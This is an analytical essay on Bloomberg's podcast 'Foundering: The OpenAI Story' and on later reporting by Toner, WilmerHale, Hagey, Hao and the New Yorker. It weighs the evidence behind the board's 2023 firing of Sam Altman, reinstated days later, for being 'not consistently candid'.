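# Ellen Huet's "Foundering: The OpenAI Story" and what later came out about Sam Altman's firing

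## What the podcast reported and how it was made

*Foundering: The OpenAI Story* is a five-part podcast about the artificial intelligence company OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Bloomberg released it in June 2024, seven months after OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back five days later. The board said he was "not consistently candid" in his dealings with it, but did not say what he had been less than candid about. Much of the podcast is an attempt to work that out.

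The podcast's host, Ellen Huet, is an investigative journalist at Bloomberg News who previously worked for Forbes and the San Francisco Chronicle, according to Porchlight Books' author page, *Ellen Huet*. Each season follows one story from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg's *Foundering* page. Huet hosted the first season, about the office-rental company WeWork, in 2020, and wrote its scripts with the executive producer Shawn Wen. The two worked together again on the fifth, about OpenAI, which Huet describes as "an in-depth character study" of Altman in *Selected Writing*, on her own site. She gave its central question as "Should we trust him?" in an interview with the podcaster Ed Zitron for his *Sam Altman Is Dangerous To Silicon Valley* (2024).

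### A nonprofit board over a for-profit company

The firing is hard to understand without knowing OpenAI's unusual structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can, benefits all of humanity. Elon Musk had pledged most of the money. In *OpenAI Part 2* (2024), Huet recounts how that arrangement broke down. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold a majority of the equity. He left in 2018 and took his funding with him. Altman became chief executive and tried unsuccessfully to raise money for the nonprofit.

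So he set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit. The company could take investment and give employees equity, but it capped what investors could earn, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in 2019. Investors did not choose the directors, whose job was to protect the mission, even at the investors' expense. The directors could dismiss the chief executive by a simple majority. Altman held no equity.

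In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its leading scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent directors. Any four members could remove Altman.

### The five episodes

Bloomberg published the first two episodes on 6 June 2024 and the rest weekly through 27 June. Paying subscribers could hear the whole season by 14 June at the latest, so Huet's account reflects what Bloomberg's reporters knew by about mid-June.

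*OpenAI Part 1* (Huet, 2024) is about Altman's rise through friendships with powerful people. The most important was with Paul Graham, a founder of the startup programme Y Combinator, who met Altman when he was 19, praised him in widely read essays and made him its president in 2014. Graham also shared with him an early chance to invest in the payments company Stripe, and Altman got 2% of it for $15,000. In Lily Jamali's *The making of Sam Altman* (2024), Huet said that Altman went on to form similar alliances with the investor Peter Thiel, with Musk and with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. A companion article, Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Was Bending the World to His Will Long Before OpenAI* (2024), opens with an early example from 2005, when Altman was running a tiny startup called Loopt and secured a meeting with an executive at the phone brand Boost Mobile. The executive had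 no idea who he was, but Altman had a referral from Boost's parent company.

Part 2 covers OpenAI's early years, Musk's exit and the retreat from the founders' promise to share their work. Huet's best document is an email that Sutskever wrote within months of the founding. He argued that OpenAI should share everything for the time being because doing so helped recruitment, but that it would not need to share its science as AGI came closer. The email suggests that the promise of openness was temporary from the start. A company spokesperson told Huet that OpenAI's mission had stayed the same but its tactics had needed to change.

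*OpenAI Part 3* (2024) covers the departure of Dario Amodei and six colleagues, who founded the rival company Anthropic because they wanted safety built in from top to bottom, and then the success of ChatGPT and the fears it raised. Huet also notes that Altman wrote in 2015 that advanced AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but by 2023 was telling audiences that the changes would be good on balance. She allows that he may have changed his mind, but adds that people had complained to her privately that he tells listeners what they want to hear.

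*OpenAI Part 4* (Huet, 2024) contrasts Altman's support for unconditional basic income with the conditions he set on financial help to a relative. The family says it has offered support and still does. Part 5 covers Altman's firing.

The series also records how AI looked in mid-2024. In Part 2, Huet tells listeners that "we are still nowhere close to AGI" and describes OpenAI's best systems as statistical models that convincingly mimic people, though she also mentions experts who expected AGI within a few years and Altman's suggestion of 2028. In Part 3, she contrasts the fear of human extinction with the view of Emily Bender, a computational linguist, who calls it a distraction from harms already under way, such as labour exploitation and discrimination. Bender also considers it a form of hype, because it makes AI sound like a very powerful product. Huet's "nowhere close" applied to the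 systems of mid-2024, not to later ones. Bender's complaint about where attention and money go does not depend on how near AGI is, but progress in the technology could weaken her description of the extinction scenarios as fantasy.

### The five days, as Part 5 tells them

The story in *OpenAI Part 5* (Huet, 2024) starts with a research paper that Toner, who studied AI for a living, co-wrote in October 2023. The paper briefly compared OpenAI with Anthropic and presented Anthropic as more careful, using the release of ChatGPT as the contrast. Huet considers the passage "pretty benign", but it upset Altman. Bloomberg reported that he then went from one director to another seeking support for a vote to remove Toner, and sometimes told a director that a colleague agreed with him when the colleague did not. A source told Bloomberg that Altman once claimed a director thought Toner had "obviously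 got to go", when that director was on Toner's side.

Altman's effort backfired when Sutskever and Toner talked, two other directors joined them, and the four agreed on a plan to remove him instead. They kept the plan secret because they suspected he would outmanoeuvre them if he found out. They also kept it from Brockman, his closest ally, and told Microsoft only minutes before they told Altman.

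On Thursday 16 November Altman spoke at an international summit in San Francisco and then to a group of artists in Oakland. That night Sutskever texted to ask if they could talk at noon the next day. Altman joined the Google Meet call on Friday from Las Vegas and found four directors waiting. Sutskever told him he was fired. At 12:19 Sutskever texted Brockman, and by 12:23 Brockman was on a separate call, where he learned that he had lost his board seat and that Altman had lost his job. The board published a statement saying Altman had been "not consistently candid" and named Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, as interim chief. Brockman then resigned in solidarity with Altman.

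By Saturday investors and employees were pressing the directors to reverse the decision. On Sunday Altman was reportedly inside OpenAI's offices negotiating his return while reporters waited outside. Sutskever called a meeting of all staff, but hardly anyone came. Late that night the board appointed Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive. Shear had co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch, had been in Y Combinator's first group with Altman, and had said publicly that he considered superintelligent AI intrinsically dangerous. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

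At about 1:30 on Monday morning, a group of employees drafted a letter to the board. It became a threat to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back, and almost all of the company's nearly 800 employees signed. Huet accepts that much of this was loyalty but also points to money. OpenAI had been arranging a share sale that would have let employees sell their equity for cash, making some of them millionaires, and some investors were hinting that they would pull out if Altman did not return. She also observes that it takes some nerve not to sign such a letter once most of your colleagues have.

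Sutskever signed too. On Monday he wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Huet suggests that the staff's support for Altman, or a realistic view of his own position, may have changed his mind, though she does not claim to know. She also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Brockman's wife, Anna, had tearfully pleaded with Sutskever in the office lobby the evening before.

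Without Sutskever's support, the remaining directors gave up on keeping Altman out and negotiated terms for his return, including an investigation of his conduct and his exclusion from the board until it ended. They reached a deal on the night of Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Brockman came back with him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four to keep his.

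### What Huet concluded

Part 5 opens with Toner's paper, but Huet attributes Altman's firing to a longer pattern that included the dispute over Toner. In her judgement, the directors "had lost trust in him over time." Toner had said much the same in an interview on *The TED AI Show* shortly before the podcast came out. Huet also cites someone outside the board, Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI employee who posted during the crisis that Altman had always been nice to him but had lied to him on various occasions. Irving did not respond when Bloomberg asked for details, so his post supports the general charge but does not describe an incident that anyone could check.

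She is much less sure about Sutskever. She says he brought his downfall on himself "maybe because of his beliefs about AI safety", and her colleague Shirin Ghaffary says in the same episode that his full motivation is still unknown. In late May 2024, as Fortune (2024) reported, OpenAI had said that an independent review by the law firm WilmerHale found the board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI released only a summary of the review. The finding, as OpenAI paraphrased it, covers the board's collective reasons, so one director could still have had safety worries of his own. Huet leaves the finding out of Part 5, but listeners who hear about Sutskever's beliefs ought to have it.

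Huet calls Altman "slippery, especially when it comes to his words", and says that when he tells you something "you cannot be sure that he actually means it". Her main example is how often he told people that he could be fired. At a staff meeting in 2019 he asked Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and then a new OpenAI director, what he would do if Altman was not doing his job, and kept asking until Hoffman said he would fire him. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," Altman told a Bloomberg conference in June 2023. The board fired him five months later, and he was back within a week. Asked about this at Davos in January 2024, he said that he had accepted the decision and started thinking about what to do next, that some directors had called him the following morning, and that a board with such power needs some accountability too. To Huet, it sounds as if Altman designed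 a system to hold himself accountable and then objected when somebody used it.

That example is weaker than Huet suggests. Altman could want a board with the power to fire him and still think it fired him badly, as she partly concedes. The example also depends on whether Altman engineered his return or the directors sought it, which he disputes. Her argument about his promises of transparency is stronger. In 2023 he said that people deserved nearly unlimited time to ask him questions. At Davos, when a Bloomberg journalist asked his colleague Anna Makanju what the five days had been like for her, he cut in to ask whether they really wanted to spend their time on a "soap opera". The change is audible in the recordings. But dodging a question on stage is very different from misleading a director, and conference footage can't establish whether Altman misled his board.

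Huet doesn't conclude what the directors meant by "not consistently candid", saying "we may never know exactly". Earlier in June, she had told Zitron that there might be no neat answer.

### Where the evidence came from

Huet spent months talking to people who know Altman, according to the programme notes for David Gura's *New Details About Sam Altman's Past and What They Mean for OpenAI*. She could not attribute much of what she heard. She told Zitron that people were impressed by Altman's achievements and some had complaints about him, but they felt that speaking openly was not worth the risk. Altman had been in the public eye for almost two decades, so she also had a large archive of interviews to work through. The material in Part 5 falls roughly into the following groups.

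| Kind of evidence | What rests on it in Part 5 |
|---|---|
| Archive tape | Altman's statements that the board could fire him; his answers at Davos; Toner's accusation that he lied to other directors |
| Named interviews | Hoffman's story about the 2019 staff meeting and his criticism of the board |
| Unnamed sources | Altman's approaches to directors about Toner; the false report of one director's opinion; a remark that he wants to be "world emperor" |
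| Colleagues' reporting | Ghaffary and Rachel Metz of Bloomberg on the weekend and the staff revolt; the Wall Street Journal on Anna Brockman's plea |
| Huet's own inference | Sutskever's motives; the pull of money and peer pressure on the staff; the verdict that Altman is "slippery" |

None of the four directors who voted to fire Altman speaks to Huet in the episode. Sutskever was referring reporters to his lawyer, and Toner's voice comes from her *TED AI Show* interview, which *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) covered on 29 May. The lack of direct interviews matters most for the claim that Altman misrepresented directors to one another, the only specific act of deception towards the board that Part 5 describes. The claim rests on unnamed sources and on Toner, who was the target. Huet does not say whether any of those sources got the story from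 Toner, or whether the director whose opinion Altman allegedly invented ever confirmed it. The claim may well be right, but a listener in June 2024 could not have checked it, and sworn testimony on the matter came only later.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Huet that the account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". The spokesperson was disputing what Altman said, not denying that he had the conversations. The company did not respond to a list of questions about the episode.

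Hoffman, who had left the board in early 2023, makes the fullest case against it. He was not a neutral judge, since he was one of OpenAI's earliest donors and was on Microsoft's board when it first invested in the company. He says three of the four directors had never really had experience on other boards. Huet replies that this is not entirely true, since a few of them had served elsewhere. When Bloomberg asked Hoffman to clarify, he said he meant the boards of fast-growing technology companies. He also objects that the directors shut out Brockman, presumably because they knew he would disagree, when a competent board would want to hear the disagreement and argue it through. This objection is stronger, because the secrecy helps explain why the directors had so little support ready when the staff turned on them. As far as Huet can reconstruct it, the directors' answer was that if Brockman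 had known, Altman would have known too, and there would have been no vote.

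## What the directors, Altman and OpenAI said in public

A month before Part 5 came out, Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, publicly explained much of what "not consistently candid" meant. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), released on 28 May, she said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She said she could not share every example, but she gave several.

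She gave four examples. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 on Twitter, and that Altman did not tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund carrying the company's name. She also said he gave them inaccurate information on multiple occasions about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes were working. Her fourth example, and the only one Part 5 includes, was that he tried to push her off the board.

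Huet knew the interview, since she played clips from it. Her colleagues knew the examples too. Bloomberg's *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024) reported all three on the day the interview was released, with assistance from Rachel Metz, who also contributed reporting to Part 5. Huet's remark that "we may never know exactly" what the directors meant is literally true, because Toner was holding some examples back, but a listener would naturally take it to mean that no director had explained the phrase.

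The omission matters most in Part 5, where Huet discusses money. She describes Altman's lack of equity as one of the ways he signals good intentions, and gives him some credit for sincerity. The podcast never mentions the Startup Fund, which bears directly on this.

They also miss part of what Toner said about the weeks before the firing. She thought the press had "way overplayed" her research paper. Altman lobbied against her in late October 2023, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to fire him. Two executives, whom she did not name, had told the directors, mostly that same month, that they couldn't trust Altman and that he would not change. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documents, though Toner said they had since tried to minimise what they told the board. Huet plays Toner's remark that the directors were already talking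 about firing Altman, but leaves out the executives, whose complaints explain those talks better than the paper does.

### How far the examples support a charge of lying

The ChatGPT example is the weakest of the three. OpenAI launched the chatbot quietly, and few people there expected it to become so popular. Outside developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022. Altman gave much the same explanation when an interviewer asked him about Toner's comments in late May 2024, and he did not claim to have told the board beforehand. A board that oversees the release of AI to the public might well expect to be told about a new product. Still, nobody has produced a rule or agreement that required Altman to do so, and Toner said only that he had not informed the directors. This is poor disclosure, and it would be deception only if he had kept quiet on purpose.

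The Startup Fund is a more serious matter. Altman's ownership of it was already public when Toner spoke. In February 2024 OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to get started, that the arrangement was meant to be temporary and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. By April he no longer owned it. OpenAI's statement doesn't explain why the directors didn't know he owned the fund. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, writes in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Altman, that one director found out after overhearing a guest at a dinner party in the summer of 2023 complain that the fund's profits were not going to OpenAI's investors.

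Toner complained that Altman kept presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. If OpenAI's account is right, he could have believed that was true, since he legally owned the fund but did not profit from it. But it was up to the other directors to decide whether this arrangement compromised his independence, and they could not do so without knowing about it. The fund therefore supports a charge that he failed to disclose a possible conflict of interest. Showing that he lied about it would require a record of what he told the board when the subject came up. Altman also had a more distant interest in OpenAI. In a passage that Gruber (2026) quotes, the AI critic Gary Marcus pointed out that Altman held a stake in Y Combinator, which owned part of OpenAI.

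Toner's claim about safety processes is potentially the most serious, because she said Altman gave the board inaccurate information, not just that he withheld it. It was also the hardest to assess in 2024, because she gave no dates, did not name the processes and did not repeat what Altman had said. Even if his information was inaccurate, he lied only if he knew that, and his own staff could have misinformed him. The specific approvals in dispute became public only later.

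Toner used the word "lying" for only one of her four examples, the campaign against her. She argued more broadly that Altman could always find an innocent explanation for any single incident, but that after years of such incidents all four directors concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. A board has good reason to act on that distrust, because it depends on its chief executive for most of what it knows about the company. The argument is less persuasive to outsiders, because four ambiguous incidents don't add up to a clear one, and directors who had come to distrust Altman would probably have read later incidents more harshly.

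### The WilmerHale review

OpenAI answered Toner mainly by pointing to the WilmerHale review. Bret Taylor, who became board chair after the firing, told *The TED AI Show* in a statement that he was disappointed that she "continues to revisit these issues". He cited the review's finding about what had not motivated the firing and added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

A special committee of the new board hired the firm on 8 December 2023. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the former board. They concluded that the former board fired Altman because of "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between them, and not because of concerns about safety, security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what it had told investors,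 customers and partners.

Taylor's statement does not contradict Toner. She was complaining about statements to the board, which Taylor did not include in the list of things the firing was not about. Fortune reported in December 2023 that she had also said the decision was about trust and not AI safety. Her example about safety processes fits with this, because a director can object to being misinformed about a safety process without thinking any product is dangerous.

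WilmerHale also concluded that the former directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement of 17 November had accurately recounted their decision and reasons, so the complaint about candour was not a cover for some other motive. But it found that they had rushed, had not warned key stakeholders, and had neither made a full inquiry nor given Altman a chance to respond to their concerns.

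The firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the board did not have to fire him, but leaves open whether it had good reason to. In Part 5, Metz tells listeners that the summary essentially cleared Altman of wrongdoing, which goes further than the published wording. OpenAI did not list the incidents that WilmerHale examined or say whether Altman had misled anyone. Fortune (2024) noted at the time that readers did not learn what had caused the loss of trust. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous whistleblower hotline alongside the summary, but didn't connect either to anything Altman had done.

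Toner and McCauley responded in a statement, which Huet quotes, that "deception, manipulation" and resistance to oversight should be unacceptable. They said they had told the investigators the same. Huet infers that deception played a big part in their decision, which seems fair. They were describing their own view, though, and the public summary doesn't show whether the investigators agreed.

### The exchange in The Economist

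Two days before Toner's interview came out, she and McCauley published an article in The Economist in which they stood by the decision to fire Altman. They thought later events were a bad sign for OpenAI's experiment in governing itself. According to The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024), they pointed to Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior staff who focused on safety. In a passage quoted by Hetzner, they wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, "it would have been OpenAI". Their experience had persuaded them that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and they wanted governments to step in.

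Taylor and his fellow director Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, replied in the same magazine on 30 May. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation but rejected the two women's claims about events at OpenAI. They also called Altman "highly forthcoming", as reported in Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

That description is weak evidence about the earlier dispute. Taylor and Summers joined the board after the firing, so they could vouch only for how Altman had treated them. A chief executive who has just been fired for a lack of candour and then reinstated has good reason to be open with his new board. It counts for more that they had read WilmerHale's findings and still wanted him in charge. But the company's staff had threatened to leave if he didn't return, so the new directors' confidence in him doesn't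 show that the former directors were wrong about what he had told them.

In December 2023 Toner defended the idea that even OpenAI's destruction might "align with the mission", which made it easy for critics to portray the former directors as indifferent to the company's survival. Marcus replied in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that when nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the directors took Altman back rather than let the company dissolve. He also doubted that Taylor and Summers had written their article in good faith.

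### What Altman conceded

Altman has expressed regret about his behaviour several times without accepting Toner's account. At the press conference after the review, which Huet plays a clip of, he apologised and said he could have handled a situation with a former director, evidently Toner, "with more grace and care". He said he had believed the director was harming OpenAI. Huet calls the apology half-hearted, but it is still informative because he acknowledged that he should have acted differently, though he did not say that he had misquoted anyone. That May, when an interviewer asked him about Toner's allegations, he said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

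Altman's fullest reflection came in a January 2025 blog post, *Reflections*. He called the affair "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included." He wrote that he wished he had done things differently and that he had learned the importance of a board with diverse viewpoints and broad experience. This is more generous to the former directors than his complaint at Davos a year earlier. But calling the affair a "failure of governance" recasts an accusation about his honesty as a shared management problem, and he did not go through the incidents Toner had described.

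By April 2026 Altman was defending himself again, after Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz asked in a long New Yorker profile whether he could be trusted. He called the article "incendiary" in a blog post, according to AI Productivity's *Sam Altman Responds to New Yorker Profile Questioning His Trustworthiness*.

### How Altman left Y Combinator

That profile also reopened an older dispute. In her TED interview, Toner said OpenAI's directors weren't the first to have trouble with Altman. She cited press reports that Y Combinator had fired him and that managers at Loopt had twice asked its board to fire him. If he had lost an earlier job for being untrustworthy, the directors' judgement would look much stronger.

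Huet is more careful in Part 2, where she reports that some people at Y Combinator thought Altman had taken on too much, was expanding the programme too fast and was putting his own interests first. According to one source, Paul Graham had lost confidence in him and flew in from Britain to ask him to step down. Graham wanted to avoid public drama, so they kept the story quiet.

Graham has repeatedly denied that anyone fired Altman from Y Combinator. He told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "fired" was the wrong word because Altman agreed immediately, and he gave a longer account after Toner's interview. He wrote that when OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Jessica Livingston told Altman that they should find someone else to run Y Combinator if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI. Livingston is Graham's wife and a fellow founder of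 Y Combinator. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote. Huet includes none of his denials in Part 2.

Farrow and Marantz challenged his version. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026), a post on John Gruber's technology blog, quotes their account at length. They interviewed several Y Combinator founders and partners, drew on documents from the time, and reported that partners had complained to Graham about Altman by 2018. Graham then told people that Altman had agreed to leave but was resisting in practice. In May 2019 Y Combinator announced that Altman was becoming its chairman, then edited the announcement a few months later to say that he held no formal position. They wrote that Graham once told colleagues that "Sam had been lying to us all the time." Altman told the reporters he had not resisted leaving.

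Graham replied that he remembered a narrower conversation. After Altman resigned, a partner had told him that some partners had been unhappy. Graham answered that Altman had always said they were happy, so he was "either out of touch or lying to us". He added that every president of Y Combinator tends to say the partners are happy, and that Altman's successor had been mistaken about it too. This is a plausible explanation of the quotation, but it doesn't address the report that Altman resisted leaving. That report is also hard to reconcile with Graham's earlier statement that Altman agreed at once. Graham also told the reporters that the founders had no legal power to fire anyone and could only "apply moral pressure".

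Daring Fireball objects instead that Graham kept insisting he had not removed Altman, but conspicuously never said that Altman was honest. Gruber later wrote that a person who knew several OpenAI investors had told him Y Combinator owned about 0.6% of OpenAI, worth over $5 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. He thinks journalists who quote Graham on Altman's character should disclose that interest. He is right about disclosure, although the figure comes from one anonymous source and Graham's own share of the stake is unknown.

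The two sides dispute the word "fired", but they agree that Y Combinator's founders confronted Altman and that he gave up the job. They disagree about whether he could have stayed by leaving OpenAI, and whether distrust was the reason. Huet's claim that Graham asked him to step down is better supported than Toner's claim that Y Combinator fired him, although Graham says Livingston raised the matter. Neither claim establishes that he left because he had been dishonest.

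### What the participants were in a position to know

Toner's possible mistake about Y Combinator does little to weaken her other evidence. She had no first-hand knowledge of Altman's earlier jobs and was repeating what she had read. But she was present, in person or on a call, when he spoke to OpenAI's board, and only someone who was there can say whether he told the directors about the Startup Fund. Her evidence about what he intended is much weaker. She also had a reputation to defend after months of online abuse, while Altman had his job to defend and Taylor had a company to defend.

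Legal pressure also limited what people could say. Toner stayed largely silent during WilmerHale's investigation because she had been advised to. She told the Wall Street Journal that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her during the crisis that she would breach her fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of a director, if she did not resign immediately. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, former employees who criticised the company risked losing equity they had already earned. Altman said in May 2024 that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. The shortage of named critics when Huet was reporting is therefore poor evidence that Altman had few critics. Toner was still reluctant to discuss OpenAI specifically in September 2024 (TIME, 2024).

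## What the books by Keach Hagey and Karen Hao added

In the spring of 2025, two reporters published much fuller accounts of the firing than Huet's. The Wall Street Journal ran an excerpt from Hagey's *The Optimist* on 28 March. Hagey did more than 250 interviews for the book and spoke to Altman, according to *OpenAI Saga Part 4*, a blog article about her reporting. Her account of the firing draws on dozens of interviews with insiders, according to Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*.

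Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* followed in May, and The Atlantic published an excerpt. Hao, a former Wall Street Journal correspondent, had visited OpenAI's offices for MIT Technology Review before ChatGPT existed. She did about 300 interviews and also used Slack messages and other documents. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which quotes the Atlantic excerpt at length, she spoke to more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives.

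### Mira Murati's two roles

Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. In Part 5, Huet mentions her only as the interim chief executive the board appointed when it fired Altman. In Hagey's account, she was also one of the board's most important sources, and then helped lead the revolt against it.

Sutskever phoned Toner, which he rarely did. He did not say outright what worried him, but suggested that she talk to Murati. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists Murati's complaints, based on Hagey's excerpt. Brockman reported to Murati but went around her to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed. When she raised her complaints, Altman brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she said she would not share her feedback with the board.

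The last of these matters most. If Altman made the witness's departure depend on Murati's silence, he was controlling what the directors could learn about him. That is closer to the board's public complaint than a harsh management style would be. The witness's presence alone would not show this, since a chief executive might want one in the room with an unhappy colleague.

After the firing, the directors felt unable to reveal that some of their most detailed evidence had come from Murati. Hagey writes, in a passage quoted in Reece (2025), that they "had banked on Murati calming employees" while they looked for a permanent chief executive. Instead, at one meeting, she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the excerpt. Murati also signed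 the staff letter.

This changes the explanation of the board's collapse. A listener to Part 5 would gather that the directors went ahead with almost no support inside the company. In Hagey's version, they thought the chief technology officer supported them, and their plan depended on her. But they needed her both as a secret source and as the person who would reassure the staff. They could not tell employees much about why they had fired Altman without exposing her, which left her with little to reassure them with.

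Protecting Murati doesn't explain all of the directors' silence, though. Mowshowitz points out that it was no reason to keep the explanation from Murati herself, yet the directors asked her to run the company without telling her why they had fired Altman. They could also have told the staff about ChatGPT's launch or the Startup Fund without exposing her, as Toner did in her interview six months later.

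### How much of this was already public

Reports that senior people had complained about Altman were available to Huet before Hagey's book. The Washington Post reported in December 2023 that complaints about allegedly abusive behaviour by Altman were a major factor in the firing. In March 2024 the New York Times, citing sources, reported that Murati had written Altman a private memo questioning his leadership and had taken her concerns to the board. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati says she was not involved* (2024) gives their account. She described him as winning colleagues' support for his decisions and undermining people who challenged him or took too long to decide. The directors feared that she and Sutskever might leave because of him and that other talented staff would follow.

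Murati denied much of this. She said the sources were former directors who wanted to make her a scapegoat, and that she had a "strong and productive" relationship with Altman. By her account, the board asked for her feedback and she repeated what she had already told Altman. She said she never supported the directors' actions and fought them "aggressively".

Murati's denial conflicts with Hagey's report less than it first appears to. Murati did not deny giving the board critical feedback, and since Sutskever sent Toner to her, she could fairly say that the board came to her. She could also have criticized Altman to the directors without wanting them to fire him, let alone in the way they did. Hagey's account is harder to reconcile with Murati's description of a productive relationship, and so is a remark that Hao reports. Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about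 Sam leading us to AGI", according to Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*.

Field (2026) reports that Toner later testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns added to doubts the board already had.

Huet left out the claim that Murati had complained to the board, though it was public three months before Part 5. Murati's denial may have been a reason for caution, but Huet could have reported both the claim and the denial, as she did with the dispute over what Altman told directors about Toner. Hagey added details of the complaints, the board's reliance on Murati to steady the company, and its belief that it had to protect her.

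### A year of argument over board seats

Hagey says the conflict began well before Toner's research paper. "There was a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board," she said on a technology podcast. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit*, an AI-written and human-edited summary of that interview, adds that Altman often rejected other people's candidates and proposed his friends instead.

The board had nine members until Hoffman, the investor Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left in 2023. With nine directors, removing Altman would have taken five votes, one more than the four that eventually removed him. Mowshowitz counts the three who left as Altman's allies and considers it an "epic level of incompetence" that he let them go without replacing them. That may be too harsh, because once they had gone, employees and independent directors held three seats each, and neither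 group could easily fill a vacancy against the other's wishes.

When Altman tried to remove Toner over her paper, he may have been acting on an opportunity as much as a grievance, because without her the three employees on the board would have outnumbered the independent directors. His defenders can also reasonably point out that the directors who judged him dishonest had spent a year competing with him for control of the board, which gave them another reason to read his mistakes harshly.

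### The GPT-4 approvals and the India test

Two of Hagey's examples concern the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body through which OpenAI and Microsoft reviewed powerful models before release. Microsoft says the companies set up the board's processes in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review and used the process for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

Hagey reports that in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. This is probably the kind of incident behind the vague complaint about safety processes that Toner made in her interview. Hagey gave a rough date, a named body and a number, so readers could now tell that the DSB's records and a reliable account of what Altman said would settle the matter.

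If Hagey's report is accurate, Altman gave the board false information on a subject central to its job. He may not have known it was false, for example if he had confused features awaiting review with features that had passed it. Mowshowitz argues that if the facts in Hagey's article are true, either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. This leaves out the possibility that Altman or the directors made an honest mistake. Still, a chief executive should check before telling directors that a safety body has approved something, and it would be fair to criticize Altman for carelessness even if he believed what he said.

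In the other example, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India in 2022, in a version of its Bing search engine, before the DSB had approved it. Altman did not tell the directors, according to Hagey.

The test was already public by 2025. The New York Times had reported it on 4 June 2024, two days before Bloomberg released the first episodes of the podcast. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4 and then admitted it, as two members of Congress noted in a letter to Altman in August 2024 (Warren and Trahan, 2024). In February 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 using "earlier models". That may have been true of the 2020 tests, but Microsoft gave no hint of GPT-4.

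How far the episode counts against Altman depends on what he knew. Mowshowitz writes that he "allowed" Microsoft to run the test. The New Yorker's 2026 investigation, as summarised by the Indian news site Madhyamam, puts more of the blame on Microsoft. It reports that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance and without telling OpenAI's leadership at the time. McCauley heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. His silence at that meeting was a failure of candour only if he already knew about the test. The incident was worrying for the directors either way, because they had learned by chance that a partner had bypassed one of the few formal safety checks they could rely on.

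### What Sutskever feared

Huet could only guess at Sutskever's motives. Both books offer more, though not quite the same thing.

According to Hagey, Sutskever had a professional grievance against Altman, who had promised both him and Jakub Pachocki, another leading researcher, that they could direct OpenAI's research. The company lost months of work to the resulting confusion. Mowshowitz, summarising Hagey's account, says this was when Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman. Al-Sibai says Sutskever had been waiting years for the right moment. When he came forward, some of the independent directors worried that he was a spy whom Altman had sent to test their loyalty. The directors weren't sure that the man who brought them much of their evidence was on their side, which makes it harder to argue that the firing was a long-planned plot by a united group.

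Hao writes more about what Sutskever believed about AI. By mid-2023 he thought AGI was imminent and was spending half his time on safety, after years of working mostly on making models more capable. He told a group of new researchers that "we're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI", because governments would want the technology badly enough to put its creators in danger. One researcher told Hao that Sutskever was among those who believed AGI would bring "literally, a rapture".

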